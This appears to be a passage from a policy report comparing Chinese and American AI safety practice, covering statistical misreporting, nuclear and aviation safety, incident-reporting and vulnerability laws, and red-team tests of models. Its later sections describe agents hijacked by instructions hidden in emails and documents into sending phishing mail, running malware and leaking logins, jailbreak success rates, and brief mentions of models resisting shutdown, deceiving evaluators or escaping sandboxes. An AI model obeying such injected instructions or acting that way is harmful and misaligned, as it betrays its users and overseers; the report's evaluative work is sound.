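The coefficient β is the elasticity of GDP with respect to light in a democracy, or roughly the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent. The coefficient θ is the additional rise that an autocracy reports for the same increase in light. If light follows true growth equally well everywhere, θ measures exaggeration, and the ratio (β + θ)/β is the factor by which autocracies inflate their growth. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of an autocracy that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent.

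The gap might exist because autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, for example through heavy industry rather than new towns. Martinez checked for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity, and the gap remained. His best evidence is that the gap varies with the incentive and the opportunity to exaggerate. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier draft with a smaller sample, he found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections. The gap appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate from government records, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also count. Growth that produces less light would not obviously cause this pattern.

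Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not designed for economists and that their data can make comparisons over time misleading. The older instruments, which Martinez used, could not record brightness above a certain level and made light appear to spill beyond its source. In an example from Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson's *Lost in Translation?* (2025), the estimated link between light and children's weight was 1.5 times as large with the older data as with newer data. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) adjust the series for both faults and for changes of satellite, and find that the adjusted series predicts local development better. Such errors would produce a false gap only if they were worse in autocracies, and the gap Martinez found remained after he checked for changes of satellite and the limit on brightness.

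China is among the countries with the largest excess in the draft. Its economy grew to more than 3.3 times its 1992 size by 2008 in the official data, but to just under 2.5 times after the draft's correction. Martinez cites other economists who find no manipulation in Chinese figures, or who even find understatement.

His results also indicate that outside checks can make autocracies report more honestly. The gap was absent among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing economic data, although more honest governments may be the ones that choose to sign up. Public disclosure may work similarly. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares cities' rankings by reported GDP with their rankings by light. Cities over-reported less where social-media articles gave specific economic data, but articles without data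 had no such association.

### Disasters and epidemics across countries

Deaths from natural disasters are a closer measure of safety than growth figures, which measure honesty. Matthew Kahn compared these deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 (*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, 2005). Governments don't cause earthquakes, so differences in deaths mostly reflect how well countries build, prepare and rescue people. Kahn found that rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and that democracies also had fewer deaths. If autocracies under-report their dead, democracies' true advantage is larger than the recorded deaths suggest. But democracies also tend to be richer and to have more capable public services, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effects of these from the effect of elections.

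Comparisons of industrial accidents must also account for economic policy. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* uses data from 127 countries to examine whether business-friendly regulation, open trade and a smaller state make disasters more likely. *Dying for Globalization?* examines a related question about foreign economic ties in 137 countries. These are common causes in the sense used here, since both elected and unelected governments adopt such policies.

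In epidemics, even which political system appears to do better depends on how countries report deaths. During the Covid-19 pandemic, autocracies tended to report fewer deaths than democracies. Susumu Annaka found that the transparency of countries' data helped explain the difference (*Political Regime, Data Transparency, and COVID-19 Death Cases*, 2021). Elections do not guarantee an accurate count, though. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official Covid toll. The Indian government disputed the estimate.

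### Three nuclear accidents

Studying single accidents shows in more detail what people knew and when they said it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011 happened in democracies, the United States and Japan, while the Chernobyl accident in 1986 happened under Soviet one-party rule.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
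| Immediate cause | Stuck valve and misleading indicator | Unstable reactor, run outside safe limits during a test | Tsunami flooded the backup power supply |
| Earlier warning | Same valve fault at an Ohio plant, 1977 | Fuel damage in the same reactor type near Leningrad, 1975 | Operator's own estimate of a wave above 15 metres, 2008 |
| First public news | Same morning | After almost three days | Same day |
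| What people held back | Company played down the damage at first | Authorities hid design faults and blamed the operators | Company avoided the word "meltdown" for two months |

In all three cases somebody had a warning that could have prevented the accident. Democratic institutions did not prevent the failures at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. Three Mile Island's reactor manufacturer had failed to pass on the lesson from an earlier incident in Ohio. The company that ran Fukushima had not built higher defences, and a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

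The Soviet case differs because secrecy helped keep a warning from the operators. The control rods at Chernobyl could briefly increase the reactor's power when inserted to shut it down. Specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators on duty at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency at first accepted the Soviet account that blamed the operators, but in 1992 it revised its report to give more weight to the reactor's design and the poor exchange of safety information. Secrecy thus contributed to the accident as well as the cover-up, which fits the argument that outside exposure gets faults corrected. However, the reactor type had its own dangers, and three accidents with different machines and triggers cannot show how much secrecy contributed.

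The difference in disclosure is clearer. Soviet authorities announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Two accidents at military plutonium sites in autumn 1957 allow a closer comparison. The British government acknowledged a fire at Windscale in England and within days banned the sale of milk from the surrounding area, but it kept the full inquiry report secret for 30 years. After a waste tank exploded at Mayak in the Urals, Soviet authorities moved thousands of people away but did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

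### China's civil aviation record

Chinese airlines were dangerous in the early 1990s but became much safer under one-party rule, which suggests that such rule does not reliably produce unsafe industries. Between 1992 and 1994, Chinese airlines carried about 100 million passengers, and four crashes killed more than 450 people. Between 2011 and 2022 they carried about five billion, and one crash killed 132. Deaths per passenger fell by about 99 percent between the two periods. China's aviation regulator counted more than 100 million flight hours without a fatal airline crash between August 2010 and February 2022. Including the crash in March 2022, the rate was about 0.01 fatal crashes per million hours. American passenger airlines had a comparable run, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash on that scale.

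Two journalists, Andy Pasztor in *How China Turned Around a Dismal Air-Safety Record* (2007) and James Fallows in *China Airborne* (2012), stress the role of foreign cooperation in China's improvement in air safety. Chinese regulators invited in American officials and aircraft makers, and adopted much of their training and many of their rules. Boeing cooperated because it wanted to sell aircraft in China, and Chinese airlines because they wanted to fly to countries whose regulators would check their standards. Part of the improvement also came from Chinese airlines replacing Soviet-designed aircraft with better Western ones.

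Chinese aviation became safer without elections or independent courts. Its record may even support the argument that a powerful state can raise safety quickly, since China's regulator could restrain airlines that grew too fast. But the improvement also depended on foreign regulators and manufacturers, which had no counterpart in Chinese mining, and on the fact that nobody can hide an airliner crash.

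Chinese aviation became about as safe as American aviation, but its regulator remained much less open about an accident. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. International rules call for a final report on a crash within a year where possible. The regulator published a summary of its preliminary report after a month and short statements on the first and second anniversaries, but none of these gave a cause.

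### How far the results carry over to AI

The evidence that one-party rule worsens reporting is stronger than the evidence that it worsens practice. Martinez compares political systems directly, using a measure that governments cannot alter, and the Soviet accidents are consistent with his result. On practice, the most careful study compares firms within China rather than political systems, Kahn cannot fully separate the effect of democracy from those of wealth and capable government, and aviation is a large exception to the pattern. Chernobyl suggests that bad reporting can lead to bad practice when even the people who run a dangerous system are not told about its faults.

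AI developers differ from mining firms in ways that weaken the comparison. In Fisman and Wang's account, local inspectors defer to a former mayor, whereas China's leading AI developers also deal with national regulators and have customers abroad. Mines and airlines also had established safety rules that a well-connected firm could evade or a reforming regulator could enforce. Nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so even a diligent Chinese regulator could not import a solution as China's aviation regulator did. American mining also had a poor safety record while the country was industrialising under an elected government and a free press, with more than 3,200 deaths in coal mines in 1907.

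Only some of the conditions that helped aviation are present in AI. Weaknesses in an open-weight model are about as visible to outsiders as a plane crash, but thefts and sandbox escapes are less visible. American firms profited from making Chinese aviation safer, whereas American AI developers compete with Chinese ones and the US government restricts chip sales to China.

The methods for detecting concealment transfer to AI even less well. The death-ceiling method needs a known target and many reports around it, and the night-lights method needs an independent measure of the thing reported. AI incidents so far meet neither requirement. Martinez's 35 percent is an average for economic growth across many autocracies, so it cannot be used to correct the number of incidents that Chinese developers report.

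## What Chinese and American law requires on security and incident reporting

Incident counts cannot yet show how much AI developers conceal, but legal texts show what they must report, how quickly and to whom. These texts set out the powers a state claims and the duties it imposes, though agencies may rarely use those powers and companies may not comply.

### Checks before release

China has had a national rule on releasing chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects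 individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) lists incitement to subvert state power and damage to the national image among the outputs that providers must prevent.

The measures do not cover research that a company has not released to the public in mainland China, which excludes a developer's internal tests, where agents may leave their sandboxes. A developer could probably meet its main duties under the measures without testing for agent hijacking.

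The Chinese documents that address such dangers are mostly guidance. They include the AI Safety Governance Framework, the non-binding text that proposes circuit breakers. The internet regulator updated it in September 2026. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says the new version warns of models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators and escape sandboxes. This version is probably guidance too, as its predecessors were. The national standard with the 31 risks is formally a recommendation, although a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it.

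No American federal law requires a general safety assessment before release. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control, and what precautions the developer takes when a model crosses a danger threshold. The developer chooses its own tests, and no official has to approve the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, Senate Bill 315. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

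The European Union's AI Act is stricter than California's law on these risks. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must show this another way. The Act applies to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, so Alibaba and OpenAI would have the same duties there. Of these laws, only China's allow officials to stop a release in advance, but their check concentrates on content.

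### Incident reports

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that run networks to report security incidents to the authorities. Lawmakers amended it in October 2025 to add provisions on monitoring AI risks and raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 2025, set out more detailed duties. In the table, "systemic risk" is the EU's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

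| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 measures | Companies that run networks | Incidents above set levels of harm | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, or the infrastructure's supervisor and police |
| US, federal securities rule of 2023 | Listed companies | Cyber incidents that matter to investors | 4 working days after deciding that the incident matters | The public |
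| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches | EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

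China has by far the shortest reporting deadlines, but its thresholds depend on harm already done, such as a leak of more than a million people's data or losses above 5 million yuan. An agent that left its sandbox but did little damage would probably fall below these thresholds. Separate guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services, issued in September 2025, cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but Zhang and colleagues describe these as guidance too.

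California's law has a similar gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The public is also unlikely to learn much about incidents, because reports are exempt from the state's public-records act and, from 2027, the emergency office is to publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

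Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China's 2025 measures require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that no comprehensive federal law in the United States guarantees public disclosure either. The US securities rule does not apply to private companies. Both countries require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, with exceptions. In China, a company can skip this notice if it has effectively prevented harm, unless officials order it to give notice.

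If Americans learn more about AI incidents than people in China do, laws that compel publication can explain only part of the difference. Colville notes that the public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face, the victim, and only later from OpenAI. He thinks disclosure by either victims or developers is less reliable in China, because both answer to the authorities. California also protects employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers, which helps bring those dangers to light without relying on the company.

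Weak reporting arrangements are common elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report doesn't rank countries, so it cannot show whether democracies do better.

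### Reports of software flaws

Chinese and American law differ most over vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. As Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, recount, three Chinese agencies issued rules on them in July 2021, which took effect that September. The main duties are these:

- A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must fix it and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
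- Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the product's maker has a remedy, and may not publish code for exploiting it.
- Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign person or organisation other than the product's maker.

The rules only encourage outside researchers to report flaws to the state, and they let researchers warn a foreign maker. Some accounts describe the rules as broader. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, states that they require reports of all discovered flaws and prohibit disclosure to foreign entities. The difference matters for AI developers because their models increasingly find flaws in other people's software.

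However, officials can punish companies for not reporting a flaw even when the rules don't clearly require it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that much of the internet uses to keep records, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the two-day duty arguably did not apply. The penalty gave other Chinese companies a reason to report such flaws to the state anyway.

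American law imposes no general duty of this kind. Companies set their own policies, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to telling software vendors and open-source maintainers about the flaws it finds. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws they know about, and Recorded Future says the process generally favours disclosure.

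American agencies also keep flaws secret. The National Security Agency reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until its tool leaked and North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017. Both governments want zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges the United States to strengthen its supply of exploits. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, intelligence agencies usually spend millions looking for flaws, while China can get them through mandatory reports.

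### Delays and altered dates in China's database

Two studies by Recorded Future give the best numerical evidence that Chinese intelligence interests affect how the state handles flaws. Both concern the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which is run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (November 2017) compared how long the CNNVD and its American counterpart took to list a flaw after its first disclosure, using 17,940 publicly known flaws that appeared in both databases over two years.

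The Chinese database, the CNNVD, was usually faster, listing flaws after an average of 13 days, compared with 33 for the American one. The analysts therefore looked for exceptions, which they defined as flaws that the American database listed within about six days and the CNNVD only after more than 28. They found 268, or 1.5 percent of the total. High-severity flaws made up 43 percent of these exceptions but only about a third of all flaws. In one group of Cisco flaws disclosed on the same day, the CNNVD listed the least severe after 42 days and the others after 148.

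We would expect this pattern if intelligence officers held back the most useful flaws. In one case, a suspected Chinese hacking group exploited a Microsoft Office flaw during the 57 days before the CNNVD listed it. Careful staff might also spend longer on severe flaws, but the analysts found no extra detail in the late entries they examined.

A second test offers only limited evidence that the ministry delayed Chinese entries. The analysts concluded that it probably had, because the American database was first to list 31 of the 32 flaws (97 percent) that malware linked to Chinese state hackers had exploited. But the American database was also first to list 11 of 13 flaws (85 percent) exploited by a group linked to the National Security Agency, so it may simply list important flaws quickly. The CNNVD had also listed 30 of the 32 within six days, which left little time for secret use.

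The CNNVD later backdated these entries, which is harder to explain innocently than the delays themselves. Recorded Future checked the entries again in early 2018 for *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*. It found that the original publication date on 267 of the 268 exceptions had been moved back, by 57 days on average, so that the delay disappeared. The same had happened to 72 of 75 later exceptions, which Recorded Future had not yet identified when it published its first study. A check of some ordinary entries found no changes, so CNNVD staff seem to have used Recorded Future's method to find the embarrassing ones.

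Recorded Future calls the altered dates an implicit confirmation that the ministry was vetting flaws for its own use. The alterations prove concealment, but officials might have made them because they were embarrassed by slow work. The flaws were already public, so a late entry delayed a warning to the database's Chinese users but didn't stop the maker from fixing the product. Both studies predate the 2021 rules, so they can't show that those rules changed anything.

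### Conduct after the 2021 rules

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, found that submissions to the CNVD, a Chinese vulnerability database, had dropped. Recorded Future's 2025 report describes falling public disclosure while more organisations pass flaws to the state. These trends could mean the state is keeping more flaws, but researchers may also have become more cautious about publishing.

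Analysts have read both a rise and a fall in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days as signs of stockpiling, so neither trend gives the theory much support. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took a Microsoft report, which linked the rules to increased use of zero-days by Chinese hackers, as a sign that stockpiling had probably begun. Recorded Future counts a fall from 12 Chinese zero-days in 2023 to five in 2024 and suggests that China may be saving them for later.

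Checking whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting flaws to foreign companies is a more direct test than counting attacks, because reporting is the behaviour the rules address. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) examined this kind of effect at Microsoft and Red Hat, two American software companies, and also reports comparisons that showed no effect.

### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

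On 14 August 2026 the AI developer Z.ai launched a public ledger of software flaws that its GLM models had found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim of more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. On its first day the ledger's front page listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and described only 53 as public. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) still discussed the ledger on 18 August.

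Z.ai later removed the ledger. Colville reports that the company's website now promises to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases, and he concludes that disclosure in China is "at the mercy of the government". This is plausible, since the Log4j case shows what a company risks by bypassing the state. But no order to remove the ledger is publicly known, and the company may have acted on its lawyers' advice or feared that the list would help attackers. Five of the six flaws on the front page already had CNNVD numbers, so the ledger had never been fully separate from the state's system.

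The change still matters if outsiders can no longer see how many unpublished flaws Z.ai holds, because they could not then check whether the company promptly warns the makers of the affected software.

Chinese law may soon cover such tools more directly. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), two ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on generating malicious code and limits on finding vulnerabilities.

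### Orders to help intelligence services

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law imposes a general duty to assist intelligence work, lets intelligence agencies ask companies and individuals for help, and requires everyone to keep secret what they learn about that work. People who obstruct it can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. The law requires agencies to respect citizens' rights and allows complaints about abuses, but it gives companies no procedure for asking an independent judge to cancel a request.

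Lawyers hired by Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law does not require companies to plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the law's wording matters less than whether anything restrains the state when it makes a demand. Clarke's argument is stronger for AI developers, because a narrow reading of a statute helps a company little if it cannot enforce that reading in court.

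American agencies can also compel help. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024, they can order communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. The FBI can also demand some customer records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval in advance and usually forbids the company to disclose the demand.

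American companies do challenge such orders in court. In 2007 Yahoo challenged surveillance orders under threat of fines of $250,000 a day, and lost. In 2016 Apple contested an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it. Court review forces the government to justify its demands, but doesn't guarantee that a company can protect its users. It gives less protection to foreign users of American models, because Section 702 permits agencies to target them without individual warrants.

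Public evidence that the government uses its legal power is stronger for the United States than for China. US intelligence agencies reported nearly 270,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2023. China publishes no comparable figure, and the duty of secrecy makes it unlikely that a company would reveal a request. The lack of confirmed cases involving Chinese AI developers is therefore weak evidence that none exist, but the law's text does not prove that any have occurred.

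### What follows from the form of government

Any state could choose to set deadlines, damage thresholds and checks before release, or to make reporting of flaws compulsory. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws to public cybersecurity bodies within 24 hours. This duty is narrower than the Chinese one, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned that the EU reports would create a store of unfixed flaws that could tempt intelligence agencies.

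A democracy can also make an intelligence agency responsible for defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic spying agency, and GCHQ decides which flaws to keep secret. An independent commissioner oversees those decisions, whereas no comparable outside body oversees the Ministry of State Security's use of the CNNVD. The form of government therefore affects who can check the agency's decisions more than it affects which agency receives information about flaws.

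Two other differences are more closely tied to party rule. A government with competitive elections would be unlikely to require loyalty to the ruling party's values before a model can be released. And where courts answer to the party, a company can't get independent review of an intelligence request, whatever the statute says.

China's form of government stayed the same when the vulnerability rules took effect in 2021, so, as with mine safety, it cannot by itself explain any later change in researchers' conduct. Supporting the political-system view would require evidence that one-party states adopt such rules more often than democracies do, or enforce them differently. The penalty in the Log4j case suggests a difference in enforcement, but it is only one case.

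## Tests of jailbreaking and agent hijacking

Few legal duties in either country cover a model's resistance to attack, but testers can measure it directly. Both views predict that Chinese models will resist attack less well than American ones, so finding such a gap would not support one view over the other. Comparing developers within one country, or open-weight models from both, is more useful because each comparison removes one suspected cause of the gap.

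### DeepSeek and American models in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight. The others are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private.

To test hijacking, CAISI ran agents in a simulated environment and exposed them to instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed these instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details. In a separate test, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American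 models.

The hijacking figure is hard to interpret because it is a ratio. Twelve times as often could mean 60 percent against 5 percent, or 12 percent against 1 percent, and the first would be a much greater risk to anyone using the model. The jailbreak figures are clearer, but they depend on the technique CAISI chose. Developers can train a model to resist a technique they know about, and the American developers may have dealt with this one sooner, as OpenAI had with the old trick that the China Media Project tried. Slow patching is still worse security practice, but it is a smaller failing than the gap between 94 and 8 percent suggests.

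### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026

CAISI's next two assessments of Chinese models included no jailbreak or hijacking results. In late 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship, and it later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered security again, with two hijacking tests.

The first test used 31 publicly available attacks. CAISI hid them in the emails, calendar entries and documents of an agent working in a simulated office, and tested them with four malicious goals. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best in one set of scenarios and then measured its success in another. A real attacker would also choose the best of several attacks, and using new scenarios prevents lucky successes from inflating the score. None of the attacks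 hijacked GLM-5.2.

The second test used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This ranking is less certain because the test had only five runs and covered one malicious goal and one hiding place. The other open-weight models that CAISI names, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, are also Chinese, so neither test shows how an American open-weight model would have done.

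CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without mentioning a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

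A model's refusal to write exploits is an ambiguous sign of good security, because defenders write exploits too. When American providers' filters blocked their work, Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2, and its permissiveness helped them. Refusals to answer biology questions are a better measure, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous answers.

Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The assessment found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. On average, K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes reported no jailbreak or hijacking tests. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure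 their full capability, so the assessment can't show whether K3's safeguards are weaker than American ones.

### Bare weights and filtered services

In the hijacking and refusal tests of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services, with their system-level safeguards in place, including the filters that the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. CAISI acknowledges that the Chinese developers' own services might have produced different results, especially on security and safeguards.

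This set-up suits a company choosing between running a Chinese model on its own machines and paying for access to an American one, since it tests the products the company would get. It is less useful for comparing how developers practise security, because it leaves out any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek run. The gap in biology refusals, for example, could come from differences in training, filters or both.

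Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, avoided this problem in *Security Stress Test* (2026) by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so any filters the company runs there were active. The model refused every direct request for help with unconventional weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks that require little skill, and each succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every area. One was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

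Testing bare weights therefore doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks. The old jailbreak is also evidence about security practice, since DeepSeek released a new model without fixing a publicly known flaw. But Struppek and colleagues did not test an American model in the same way, so their results don't show how large the gap between Chinese and American models would be with both sides' filters on. Filters can make a large difference. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, reports that the provider's filter changes some estimates for Kimi K3 several-fold.

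### A hijacking contest with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from American and Chinese developers. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. The organisers disguised the models' names, so prejudice about Chinese models could not influence participants' efforts.

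CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers hijacked every model at least once. The most and least vulnerable models were both American. Attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 4.8 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K2. Attackers hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario each was tested in, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37.

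These rates depend partly on who attacked which model and how hard they tried. To remove these differences, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. They used slightly fewer attacks on models that cannot process images, including Kimi K2. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Repeated attacks that succeeded |
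|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba, China | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon, US | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, US | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning step | Moonshot, China | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning step | Moonshot, China | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 2.5% |

Amazon's model did about as badly as Alibaba's, although Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, operates in a democracy and keeps the model's weights private. Political system and openness can't explain that result, and lack of money is unlikely to. Capability doesn't explain much of the variation either. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test were hijacked slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude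 that robustness depends more on a model's family and how its developer trained it.

The second set of rates has its own bias, because the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so weak models contributed more attacks than strong ones. Only 44 of the attacks had originally worked against Opus 4.5. Each model's test also included the attacks that had already worked against it, which raises the rates for the weakest models. The order is similar to that in the contest, with Claude and GPT models among those with the lowest rates, but the differences between models are less reliable.

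Attacks also carried over from one country's models to the other's. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers everywhere train models to follow instructions. If they are right, immature technology explains why all the models can be hijacked, which fits the common-causes view, but it doesn't explain why attacks succeed so much more often on some models than on others.

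The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the contest's scenarios, and employees of all but Amazon are among the co-authors, whereas no Chinese developer is represented. If these companies used their knowledge of the scenarios to prepare their models, the results would favour them. Amazon's poor result suggests that helping with the design did not guarantee an advantage.

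### Open-weight models from both countries

All the Chinese models in the contest were open-weight, while all but one of the American models were closed. Meta trained the exception, SecAlign 70B, specifically to resist hijacking, but Dziemian and colleagues still group it with the three Chinese models as generally less robust than the closed ones. This suggests that part of the apparent gap between the countries reflects a difference between open and closed models.

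OpenAI's models provide another comparison, because the company makes both open-weight and closed models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports on agents running on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Attacks hidden in the agent's data succeeded 32.8 percent of the time, and harmful requests from the user succeeded 70 percent of the time. The model was substantially less safe than every closed model in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Neither country nor company can explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, since they share both.

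An attacker can send a model the same email whether or not its weights are public, so publishing the weights does not in itself make the model easier to hijack this way, and the cause must be something that tends to accompany publication. Two possible explanations would apply in any country: open-weight models are often smaller and less capable, as gpt-oss is, and a developer may work harder on a product it sells and has to answer for than on one it gives away.

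Refusals show a different pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Reflection AI, compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models. One test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent of them, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss 61.3 percent. None of the other models refused more than 35.9 percent. They included all eight Chinese models, but also Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia.

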